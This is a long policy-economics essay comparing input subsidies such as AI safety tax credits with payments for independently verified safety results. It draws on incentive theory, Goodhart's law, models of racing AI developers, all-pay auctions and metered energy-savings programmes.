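# Paying for verified safety outcomes instead of safety spending

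## What it means to pay for a safety result

An outcome payment is money, or some other benefit, that a payer gives only after somebody has checked that a stated result was achieved. Utilities pay this way for energy savings that a meter confirms, and the US government does so for carbon dioxide that a company has stored underground. An input subsidy goes to anyone who spends money on a listed activity, such as research, whatever the activity achieves. The tax credits that American advocates and law professors have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) safety are mainly input subsidies. Under an outcome payment, an AI company would receive the money only after an outside party had confirmed that, say, its protective measures work.

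The argument for public money, whether it pays for safety spending or safety outcomes, starts from who gains and who loses. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, keeps the revenue from a more powerful model, while other people bear much of the damage if the model fails or a criminal misuses it. These companies therefore tend to spend less on safeguards than the public would like. (A safeguard is a technical measure or procedure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack.) *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that for every dollar AI companies spend on safety, they spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on making their models more capable. That estimate compares budgets, and a larger safety budget does not necessarily make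 the public safer.

Several steps lie between safety spending and a safety outcome. A developer pays engineers, who do some work, such as building a filter. If the filter stops attackers, it prevents some harm that would otherwise have happened. Any step can fail even if the previous one succeeded. Careful engineers can build a filter that a clever user bypasses in an afternoon, and a sound filter can guard against an attack that nobody was going to try. A government can tie a subsidy to any of these steps.

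| Link | What the government pays on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Dollars that the developer books as safety research | The research yields nothing |
| Activity | A test that the developer ran, or a paper it published | The test was weak, or nobody can use the paper |
| Working safeguard | Outside testers tried to get past the filter and failed | The testers missed an attack, or the developer built the filter for the test |
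| Harm avoided | Fewer incidents than somebody had predicted | The prediction was wrong, or the year was lucky |

The last link, harm avoided, is the one the public cares about and the hardest to pay for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the difficulty of linking AI to specific harms or specific companies among the objections to taxing AI. A reward for harm avoided has the same problem, and the payer must also estimate incidents that never happened. So a realistic outcome payment for AI would mostly reward a working safeguard.

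### A credit for spending

In March 2025 a US advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress for a 25 percent tax credit on AI security research and responsible development. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill, and judged that lawmakers would accept an incentive more easily than regulation. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* lists eight qualifying areas, including protection against attackers, alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), data privacy and bias. A developer claiming the credit would have to spend more in those areas than it did the year before, publish its findings (redacted where security requires), and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers matters such as how it assesses risk and responds to incidents. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue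 Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of its proposal, Haykel uses the example of an imaginary developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit is a quarter of that spending, or $10 million. Haykel treats the $10 million as income on which Matrix owes no tax, which would save the company only $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. A tax credit normally comes off the tax bill itself, so it would be worth the full $10 million. On either reading, Matrix gets the money for spending on research, whether or not anything it built works.

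The rule about the previous year's spending is a simple baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. It is meant to exclude free riders, which are recipients that collect money for something they would have done anyway, but I doubt it would do this well.

*Bad Breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, explains that the general US research credit, which dates from 1981, pays only on spending above a historical benchmark. In Haykel's example, however, the 25 percent credit applies to the full $40 million. If Matrix spent $39 million the year before, spending $1 million more brings in $10 million, but if it spent $40 million, it gets nothing. A developer that spends $40 million every year never qualifies, while one that alternates between $20 million and $60 million spends the same in total and collects $15 million every second year. A company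 whose whole budget is growing fast will exceed last year's figure without any incentive.

Haykel argues that the duty to publish lets outsiders judge whether the credit produces meaningful research. This shifts the check from spending to activity, but one of Haykel's own examples suggests that may not be enough. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o to keep its market lead, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion. The cost of those evaluations would plausibly have counted as qualifying spending.

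The tax credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose would also pay for spending first and look at results only afterwards. A 2025 summary of their work on TaxProf Blog describes incentives for "verifiable safety expenditures", among them staff training, alignment research and testing against malicious attacks, and names the US tax credit for developing drugs against rare diseases as the inspiration. The IRS would verify the spending. Companies could relabel ordinary work as safety work, which critics call safety-washing. According to the summary on Arbel's site of the 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the IRS could respond by demanding detailed documentation and using industry benchmarks. The proposal would also give a credit to buyers of certified AI products and take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Taking back a payment after a later failure is known as recapture, or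 clawback when a contract provides for it.

### The same money after a check

Suppose Matrix and a rival each spend $40 million on a filter against cyberattack requests. Outside testers attack both filters, and only Matrix's holds. Under the spending credit, taken at its full value, each company collects $10 million. Under an outcome payment of $10 million for a filter that passes, only Matrix collects.

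The two schemes also affect the developer's next spending decision differently. Suppose Matrix thinks it has a 60 percent chance of passing the test and has another $5 million to spend. It could fix known weaknesses, raising the chance to 80 percent, or fund a publishable study that would not change it. The credit adds $1.25 million for either choice. The outcome payment adds nothing for the study but an average of $2 million for the repairs, because they raise the chance of earning $10 million by 20 percentage points. The main reason to prefer outcome payments is that the government does not have to know which activities make AI safer, and the developer, which knows more, has a reason to pick the ones that do. One objection is that the unrewarded study might have led to much better filters five years later.

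Someone has to check the safety result, and in a third-party assessment a body outside the developer does this. Assessors of AI give a model tasks to find out what dangerous things it can do, attack its safeguards as a criminal would, and compare the developer's conduct with its published safety policy. The assessment is called an audit when the assessors check against a stated standard. An audit may end in a certificate, a formal statement that the developer met the standard on a given date. The date matters because developers change their models and attackers find new methods, so a filter that passed in March may fail in June. Recapture would let the government recover the money in such a case.

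### The theory of paying on a measure

Economists usually describe performance pay as a fixed sum plus a rate times a measure. In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pay is

$$w = \beta + \alpha x$$

where $\beta$ is the fixed sum, $\alpha$ the rate and $x$ the measure. In the simplest version $x$ equals the recipient's effort $t$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If effort costs the recipient $C(t)$, the contract is worth

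$$\beta + \alpha t - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

to it, where $r$ stands for how much it dislikes risk. The last term is the risk premium, which the payer has to cover if the recipient is to accept pay that depends partly on luck. It grows with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the premium.

A payer therefore sets a lower rate when the measure is noisy. For a task that does not compete with any other, the best rate is $B/(1 + r c \sigma^2)$, where $B$ is the value to the payer of one more unit of effort and $c$ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. The recipient should get the full value of the extra unit when $r c \sigma^2$ is 0, half when it is 1, and a fifth when it is 4.

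A large AI developer can bear risk far better than a salaried worker can, but paying it for a noisy measure can still cause problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that a recipient able to waste resources on pushing up the measure creates the same problem as noise, and that the best payment rate can be exactly the same. The theory also predicts that firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain settings, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds little support for this in the research. It suggests that a payer in an uncertain setting often does not know what the recipient ought to do, and so pays for output and leaves the choice of method to the recipient. This explanation fits AI safety fairly well.

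A measure that misses part of the job causes more trouble. Suppose a developer divides its effort between a task that assessors can measure, such as blocking known attacks, and one that they cannot, such as looking for dangers nobody has thought of. Leaving noise aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best rate for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and $k$ is the amount of unmeasured effort that the recipient drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If both tasks are worth 1 and $k$ is one half, the rate falls from 1 to 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 3, the rate becomes minus 0.5, and the payer would do better to discourage high scores than to reward them.

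Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care or the quality of the builder's advice. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, shifts all of the builder's attention to speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the owner should therefore pay a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often do include bonuses or penalties for timing, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a government could pay more for one AI safety result as assessors got better at measuring the others.

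How far this applies to a developer depends on $k$. Unlike an individual worker, a company can hire, so effort on one task need not reduce effort on another. But some resources are scarce even in a rich company. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team until 2024, wrote when he resigned that the team had at times been "struggling for compute", the processing power that AI research runs on. If safety teams share a limited allocation, a payment for passing tests could well draw it away from open-ended research. A government might fund that research separately through grants, though this would not add processing power inside the developer.

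Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes every performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it carries. In the safety chain, spending carries almost no risk for the recipient, who controls it, but rewarding it distorts effort badly. A count of harms distorts effort little but depends heavily on luck, and a safeguard test lies between the two. Raising the reward for whatever assessors measure badly makes gaming worse, as *Misaligned Agents* (2026) notes in a study of managers' pay. Gaming means raising the measured result without raising the thing it stands for. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

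### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of this worry comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about the British money supply, which had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity until the authorities tried to control it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in an article on the auditing of British universities (Strathern 1997).

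*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law. The mildest, called regressional, needs no bad intentions. A test score is part quality and part luck, so a payer who picks high scorers also picks lucky ones. If luck spreads scores as widely as real differences between developers do, a developer that scores ten points above the average is, on average, only five points better. The extremal kind occurs when a measure moves outside the range in which people studied it. A filter that blocks more harmful requests is usually better, but a developer can reach a perfect score by blocking nearly everything, including harmless requests.

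In the causal kind, the payer's action breaks the link between the measure and the outcome. A government that published its test questions to help developers prepare would raise scores and learn less from them. In the adversarial kind, the recipient has aims of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An AI developer that trained its filter almost entirely on the assessors' favourite attacks would be doing something similar.

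The blog essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that people read too much into Goodhart's law. A thermostat targets the same temperature it measures without spoiling the measure, and the number of smallpox infections was a good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox was winning. On this view, Goodhart's point concerned proxies, and the remedy is to target the thing one cares about. For AI, that would mean paying on a lagging indicator, a count of harm that has already happened, such as security breaches. There were many smallpox cases to count, but the worst accidents people fear from AI have not happened, so the count would be zero for both careful and careless developers. The payer would have to fall back on a leading indicator, a measurable condition thought to precede accidents, such as a safeguard that fails under test or an overdue repair. Leading indicators are proxies, and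 developers can game them.

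## A model of competing AI developers under three kinds of incentive

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formulas describe one payer and one recipient. AI developers also compete with one another, and a developer that spends more on safety may lose the market to one that spends less. Economists study this with race models, in which several developers decide at the same time how much to put into safety and how much into winning. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager built such a model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and later used it to compare a subsidy for safety spending with rewards and penalties that depend on a certificate.

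### The race

Each developer buys compute and splits it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning a single prize. The winner takes the whole prize and the others get nothing. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a loss. Measured in units of the prize, developer $i$ can expect

$$u_i = \sigma q_i - (1-\sigma)\,d_i - r\,(X_{s,i} + X_{p,i})$$

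Here $\sigma$ is the probability that no developer causes a disaster, and $q_i$ is developer $i$'s chance of winning, which equals its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The first term is the developer's expected prize. The second is its expected loss from a disaster, where $d_i$ is the amount it loses if one happens. The third is the cost of its compute, with $X_{s,i}$ units for safety and $X_{p,i}$ for performance at a price of $r$ per unit.

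A developer's safety level $s$ is its odds of avoiding a disaster, so its probability of avoiding one is $s/(1+s)$. Jensen and colleagues mostly treat the developers' risks as independent, so the probabilities multiply. Two developers at level 4 each avoid disaster with probability 0.8, and both avoid it with probability 0.64. At level 9, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.81. Four developers at level 9 are together about as dangerous as two at level 4, since all four avoid disaster with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

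Suppose the prize is worth \$10 billion, a disaster would cost each of two developers \$5 billion, they perform equally well, and moving from level 4 to level 9 costs an extra \$1 billion. If only one of them moves, $\sigma$ rises from 0.64 to 0.72, and that developer's payoff is 0.72 × \$5 billion − 0.28 × \$5 billion − \$1 billion = \$1.2 billion. The table gives one developer's payoff in billions of dollars, leaving out what it would spend in any case.

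| This developer | Rival stays at 4 | Rival moves to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Moves to 9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Each developer earns more by staying at 4, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay and get \$1.4 billion each, although each would get \$2.1 billion if both moved. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because the safer developer pays the whole \$1 billion while its rival gets half of the benefit. People outside the two companies would also gain, but the formula doesn't include their gain.

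### Cheaper compute

The simplest way to help would be to make compute cheaper and let developers use it as they like. Whether this improves safety depends on how much harder a more powerful model is to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues write a developer's safety level as

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is performance, $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each task, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and $\theta$ is the penalty that extra performance imposes on safety. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute raises safety only if $\theta$ is smaller than $\alpha/\beta$. Take $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as one half, and let a developer double both kinds of compute. With $\theta$ at 0.5 its safety level rises by 19 percent, and with $\theta$ at 1.5 it falls by 16 percent.

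In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer improves safety, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn that this depends on developers caring only about winning, and not about having a powerful model sooner. A smaller subsidy can make everyone less safe, even if it goes to the developer that fears a disaster most, since its rival may cut corners to keep up. In a blog post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen found fairly consistently that a government forced to charge one developer more for compute should charge the cautious one, but was not sure why. These patterns come from solving the model numerically for many parameter values, so they are regularities rather than proofs. Still, they count against giving money to whichever company has the best reputation for safety.

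### Three incentives compared

The 2023 paper left payment for a committed level of safety to future work. Jensen summarises that work, again with Trager and Emery-Xu, in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. The first incentive is a discount on compute that developers may use only for safety research. The second requires a third party to audit each developer's spending plans and certify those that will reach a threshold level of safety. Certified developers get a discount on all their spending, including spending on performance. The third replaces the discount with a penalty for developers that fail the audit. According to Jensen, all three promote safety better than an unconditional discount, and the second and third can be significantly more effective than the first in both cost and safety.

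In the two-developer example, suppose each developer already spends \$800 million to be at level 4. If one moves to level 9 while the other stays, it spends another \$1 billion and gains \$800 million, so the government has to cover a gap of \$200 million. A discount on safety compute must reach 20 percent to close that gap, and it applies to the whole \$1.8 billion, so it costs the government \$360 million per developer. A payment for certified level 9 need only be slightly more than \$200 million. The discount's extra cost goes to safety work the developer would have done anyway, which is the free-rider problem of the tax credits. Because the payment requires level 9, a developer also cannot collect it and stop at level 6.

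A penalty of slightly more than \$200 million for staying at level 4 has the same effect on the developers' choice and costs the government only the price of the audits. If both developers move to level 9, neither pays the penalty. Each ends up with \$2.1 billion instead of \$1.4 billion, so each would vote for the rule because it also binds its rival. Jensen adds that developers may prefer more severe penalties if needed to keep competitors from defecting. In the example, however, both would be worse off under the rule and would lobby against it if the move cost each of them more than \$1.7 billion.

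Jensen distinguishes the certified subsidy from a subsidy for companies that already look safe. A developer qualifies for the certified subsidy only if it will meet the target after receiving the money, which prevents a careful company from using it to race. Any company can qualify, so a less careful one can get the subsidy without taking more risks.

### Wrong certificates and bought ones

The certifier in this model reads spending plans and makes no mistakes. A plan shows how much compute a developer will use, and the certifier has to work out the safety level from that. This requires knowing $A$, the productivity of safety research, which developers disagree about in one part of the 2023 paper. If the certifier thinks safety research is twice as productive as it is, a developer certified at level 9 is really at 4.5, and two such developers avoid disaster with probability 0.67 instead of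 0.81. The same thing happens if $\theta$ is 1 and a developer doubles its model's performance after the audit. The certified subsidy therefore pays for planned spending, and it counts as an outcome payment only because the model assumes a known rule for turning spending into safety.

Suppose the certifier tests the safeguards themselves and sometimes gets the answer wrong. Let $f$ be the chance that an unsafe developer passes and $m$ the chance that a safe one fails. A payment $G$ then adds only

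$$G\,(1 - m - f)$$

to the reward for being safe. If both errors happen one time in ten, the government has to offer \$250 million instead of \$200 million to close the gap. If unsafe developers pass 60 percent of the time, it has to offer about \$670 million, and if the test is a coin toss no payment will work. Penalties weaken in the same way and also hit some careful developers. With a \$250 million fine and one safe developer in ten failing, a careful company loses \$25 million on average, which is still a good deal for it if its rival becomes safer too. So the argument survives honest mistakes, at a higher price.

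Paying for verified outcomes works much less well if developers can get certificates without doing the safety work. Suppose a developer can do this for \$100 million, either by hiring a lenient assessor or by tuning its filter to the attacks the assessor usually tries. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could hire lenient assessors when they chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Earning the certificate honestly costs the developer a net \$200 million, so it takes the cheaper route. Raising the payment does not help, because developers collect it either way.

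Recapture changes this. If the government has a one-in-four chance of discovering the false certificate and taking back the payment, a dishonest developer expects to lose a quarter of it, so honesty is more profitable once the payment exceeds \$400 million. Otherwise the government has to make false certificates more expensive to get, for example by choosing the assessors itself.

### Developers that sell to other firms

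The developers in the race are rivals, but many AI products are built by two companies in turn. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety threshold for the second company alone can make the product less safe.

In Laufer and colleagues' basic example, the two companies share revenue equally, and the cost of safety grows with the square of the effort. Without any rule, the general-purpose developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. A rule requiring the specialist to reach 0.4 lowers the final product's safety to 0.4. The general-purpose developer now does nothing on safety, because the specialist must still reach 0.4, and this raises the safety part of the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.2.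 They prove that such backfiring thresholds exist in every game of this type in which both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule.

Thresholds for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the example, the combined payoff is highest when the threshold is 0.5 for the general-purpose developer and 1 for the specialist. Safety doubles and both companies earn more, because each can count on the other to meet its threshold. Jensen gives the same reason why rivals might welcome penalties.

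Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one model provider that serves several competing firms and does not find the backfiring. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum below what the firms already do has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition between the specialists and bargaining over fees. Under either analysis, a government that pays for a threshold below current practice gets no extra safety for its money.

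Tsoy also compares ways to increase safety. Audits that enforce a minimum, and fines for accidents, raise investment in safety without public money, but they reduce profits and may lead firms to give up the model or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies for safety investment raise both safety and profits but use public money, part of which the government could recover by taxing the companies that gain. Jensen and colleagues' 2023 model does not capture the risk that fines drive developers out, because no developer in it can fully leave the race. A real developer could move abroad, so the penalty is probably less cost-effective than it appears in the two-developer example.

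Tsoy's results apply to small, frequent errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancellation. The agency loses customers when this happens, so it already has a reason to pay for a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where that incentive is weakest, and assumes perfect enforcement.

### Rewarding the safer model

A fixed threshold gives a developer no reason to go beyond it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) at the University of Maryland tried to solve this with an auction in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. Every developer submits its model to a regulator, which bans models below a minimum level of compliance. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the more compliant model in each pair. A developer's bid is the money it has spent on compliance,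 which it cannot recover if it loses, so economists call this an all-pay auction.

Developers in the model spend more than the minimum because an extra dollar now improves their odds of winning the premium. Bornstein and colleagues report over 20 percent more compliance and 15 percent more participation than under simpler mechanisms.

Whether a model wins a premium still depends partly on luck. Suppose the minimum score is 90 and four models score 91, 92, 95 and 97. If the draw pairs 91 with 92 and 95 with 97, the model that scored 92 wins a premium and the one that scored 95 does not.

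The size of the premium matters more. The paper mentions a \$10,000 tax credit as one possible premium and gives an example in which Google values releasing a new model at \$3 billion. At those amounts the credit would make no difference to Google, but faster approval might be worth a great deal.

The auction needs a better measure of safety than anyone has. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator's test data resemble the developer's, that a single number can measure compliance, and that more spending always increases it. TRAILS's *Harnessing Market Forces*, an article from the Maryland researchers' institute, notes that a government would first have to set up a regulator and that there is still no common standard for measuring model safety. A competition for the highest score also encourages gaming more than a fixed threshold does, because developers gain from every extra point,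 even above the level a threshold would require.

### The number of developers and their speed

A certified subsidy puts more resources into the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. This may be dangerous when many firms are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

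When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at that critical number of firms. Below it, extra resources can improve safety because developers can spend more on both safety and speed, but above it they increase the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. If the finding carries over to the three incentives, a crowded field is a reason to prefer the penalty, which adds nothing to any developer's budget. With many firms, a certified subsidy would be safer as a fixed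 sum for safety work than as a discount on everything.

Race models also differ on whether a safety reward should be allowed to speed developers up. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) counts it as a benefit that rewarding safe developers may speed up development while keeping their choices safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), speed is the main source of danger because safety researchers need time to learn how to control each more powerful model.

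Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord may lower risk somewhat but does not slow the race, since each developer gains as much as before from going faster. The model starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe when three developers race. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. Forcing every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute lowers the probability to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent.

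A required share of compute, however, is a rule about spending. The AI Futures Project's scenario also includes a rule about results, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Under that rule, the probability falls to about 40 percent. Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause. A developer that must show a safety result before continuing has to slow down when it cannot.

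## Energy savings paid by the meter, and the baselines behind them

A utility that wants its customers to use less energy can pay for insulation and new furnaces, or it can pay for the energy they save. Because buildings have meters, paying for savings is easier than paying for safety in the race models, where a certifier had to infer safety from a spending plan. But a meter records only the energy a building used, so someone has to estimate how much it would have used without the work. Most of the honest disputes about metered payment, and most of the cheating, concern this estimate, called the baseline.

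### Predicted and measured savings in Michigan

Most American efficiency programmes have not used meter readings to calculate savings. An engineer estimates in advance what an insulation job will save, and the programme credits the job with that amount regardless of the actual savings. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) cites a 2012 survey in which regulators in 81 percent of the states with significant efficiency programmes relied on such estimates.

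Fowlie and her co-authors tested the estimates on the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest American home energy-efficiency programme. Since 1976 it has improved the homes of over 7 million low-income households at no cost to them. Before each job, a local agency inspects the house and uses a computer tool to project the savings from each possible improvement. The programme pays only for improvements whose projected savings at least cover their cost, so in a sense it already pays for results, though they are forecast rather than measured.

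The researchers could not turn eligible families away to create a control group, so they randomised which households they encouraged to join. They took about 30,000 Michigan households and gave a random quarter of them home visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork. After almost 7,000 visits and more than 32,000 calls, about 6 percent of the encouraged households had joined the programme, compared with less than 1 percent of the others.

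A 5-point difference in participation is enough to estimate the effect. Suppose energy use in the encouraged group fell by 0.75 percent relative to the rest. Only 5 households in every 100 joined because of the encouragement, so those 5 must account for the whole difference, which means they cut their use by 15 percent on average.

The actual estimate was a cut of 10 to 20 percent. That is a substantial help to a poor family, but it was only about 30 percent of what the tool had projected, and the work cost about twice as much as it saved. Together, these ratios imply projected savings of around \$1.67 for each dollar spent and actual savings of about 50 cents. Even counting the benefits of lower pollution, Fowlie and colleagues put the social rate of return at minus 7.8 percent a year. They put the cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide at about \$200, when the US government valued the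 damage from a ton at roughly \$38.

One possible explanation is that families turned up the thermostat because a weatherized house costs less to heat, which economists call the rebound effect. To check, surveyors visited homes on cold days in March and April 2013 and measured indoor temperatures with two thermometers. They found no sign that weatherized homes were significantly warmer. The remaining explanations are that the tool overestimated the savings, crews did poor work, or both.

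NASCSP, an association that represents the weatherization agencies, called the study "seriously flawed" and said that it gave an unbalanced account of the benefits of efficiency. The study's results may not generalise, since the work took place in a single state during a surge in stimulus spending. National funding had risen from \$450 million a year to almost \$5 billion, and Michigan's agencies had to spend their share by March 2012, which made careful workmanship harder. The randomised estimate also applies only to families that needed a push to apply. But Fowlie and colleagues report that a separate study of homes in a different setting found gas savings of 29 percent of the engineering prediction, so Michigan's result was probably not an anomaly.

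A contractor paid a fixed price loses nothing when a job saves only a third of what the tool predicted, and neither does a utility that has already claimed the projected savings. Fowlie and colleagues point out that parties with a stake in the results, such as utilities facing sanctions for missing their targets, commission many of the industry's own evaluations. Metered payment is meant to change this by tying payment to actual energy use.

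### From the meter to the payment

Paying for measured energy savings is older than the smart meter. In the early 1990s, two Oregon utilities were paying contractors for measured savings in low-income homes. By 2017 there was enough experience for a national study, NRDC's *Putting Your Money Where Your Meter Is*. A 2015 California law encouraged the approach by letting utilities count savings relative to a building's own past consumption.

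The calculation starts with a year of meter readings from before the work. A full year matters because it includes both a winter and a summer. An analyst then fits a model that links the building's use to the weather, typically something like

$$E = 365\,b + hH + cC$$

where $E$ is the year's electricity use, $b$ is the daily use that has nothing to do with the weather, such as lights and the refrigerator, and $H$ and $C$ are heating and cooling degree days. Degree days count how cold or hot a year was: a day that averages 10 degrees below the temperature at which the house needs heating adds 10 to $H$. The coefficients $h$ and $c$ are how much electricity the house uses per degree day.

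Take a house whose past readings give 16 kWh a day for $b$, 1.2 kWh for $h$ and 1.6 kWh for $c$. The year before the work was mild, with 2,500 heating and 500 cooling degree days, and the house used 9,640 kWh. Then a contractor seals and insulates it. The next year is harsher, with 3,000 heating and 600 cooling degree days, and the model predicts

$$365 \times 16 + 1.2 \times 3{,}000 + 1.6 \times 600 = 10{,}400 \text{ kWh}$$

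The meter records 9,200 kWh, so the programme credits the contractor with 1,200 kWh. If it had only compared the two years' bills, it would have credited 440 kWh, penalising the contractor for a cold winter.

But suppose that similar homes nearby, which had no work done, also used 5 percent less than their models predicted, perhaps because electricity prices rose or people replaced old bulbs. Five percent of 10,400 is 520 kWh, which this house would presumably have saved anyway, so only 680 kWh are due to the programme. At 10 cents per kWh, adjusting the baseline for this reduces the year's payment from $120 to $68.

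| Baseline | Savings credited | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's bill | 440 kWh | \$44 |
| Last year's use, adjusted for weather | 1,200 kWh | \$120 |
| Adjusted for weather and for untreated homes | 680 kWh | \$68 |

The untreated homes serve as a comparison group, as the control households did in Michigan, but less reliably because nobody assigned homes to the two groups at random.

A metered programme pays as the readings come in, often over a year or more, whereas an ordinary rebate is paid soon after installation. If the insulation slumps in the second winter, the payments shrink automatically and the payer has no money to recover. However, somebody has to finance the work in the meantime. In many programmes this is an aggregator, a company that combines the jobs of several contractors, may pay them up front, and receives the metered payments later.

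Aggregators also pool buildings, and the scheme would hardly work if they didn't. A home's energy use changes when its occupants have a baby, buy a freezer or go travelling. If such events move annual use by 15 percent in a typical year, that is 1,560 kWh for the house above, more than the entire saving. The error in the average of $n$ homes is $1{,}560/\sqrt{n}$ if their changes are unrelated, or 156 kWh for 100 homes and 78 for 400. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, pooling lowers the risk premium that the payer must cover, so the payer can tie more of the money to the result. Pooling doesn't reduce the error from changes that affect all the homes together. If every home in the region uses 5 percent less because prices rose, the average of 10,000 homes is as wrong as that of 100, and the error can be detected only with a comparison group.

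A handful of companies train frontier models, so a program that paid for AI safety outcomes would have little to pool and no developer outside it whose incidents could provide a baseline.

### Programmes in California, Oregon and Illinois

Comfortable Home Rebates, a Californian programme that Franklin Energy runs for a large utility, pays for whole-home improvements on the basis of metered savings. Recurve's *Measured Pay for Performance Program Exceeds Goals* describes work by more than 70 contractors, ranging from duct sealing to heat pumps, and claims savings of 20 percent at peak times. Recurve supplies the programme's measurement, so the savings figure deserves about as much weight as any supplier's success story. The contractors' participation is better evidence on whether small building firms will accept pay that depends on metered savings, which sceptics question.

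Heat pumps make savings harder to measure. Suppose a family replaces a gas furnace that burned 60 million British thermal units (Btu) a year with a heat pump that uses 5,000 kWh, or about 17 million Btu. The home's total energy use falls by 43 million Btu, but its electricity use rises. A programme that reads only the electric meter would count this as a failure, so the payer has to decide in advance which fuels it wants to save and at which hours.

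From April 2019 to December 2020, the non-profit Energy Trust of Oregon tested payments based on both advance estimates and metered energy savings. According to its *Residential Pay for Performance Pilot Evaluation*, carried out by the consultancy Apex Analytics, households received the standard incentive for each improvement, calculated from its deemed savings, the fixed amount that the programme assumes for that type of job. Contractors could earn an extra payment for any measured savings above the deemed amount.

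This design appeals to contractors because the extra payment can only add to what a job earns. It is less attractive to the payer if energy use in each home is noisy. Suppose the deemed figure is exactly right on average and contractors do nothing extra, but each home's use varies with a standard deviation of 1,560 kWh for reasons unrelated to the work. About half of the homes will appear to beat the deemed amount by luck. If the payer rewards those and charges nothing for the others, it pays for an average of about 620 kWh per home that nobody saved. Basing payment on the average of 100 homes reduces this to about 62 kWh per home. Rewarding an AI developer for good test results while ignoring bad ones would create the same problem.

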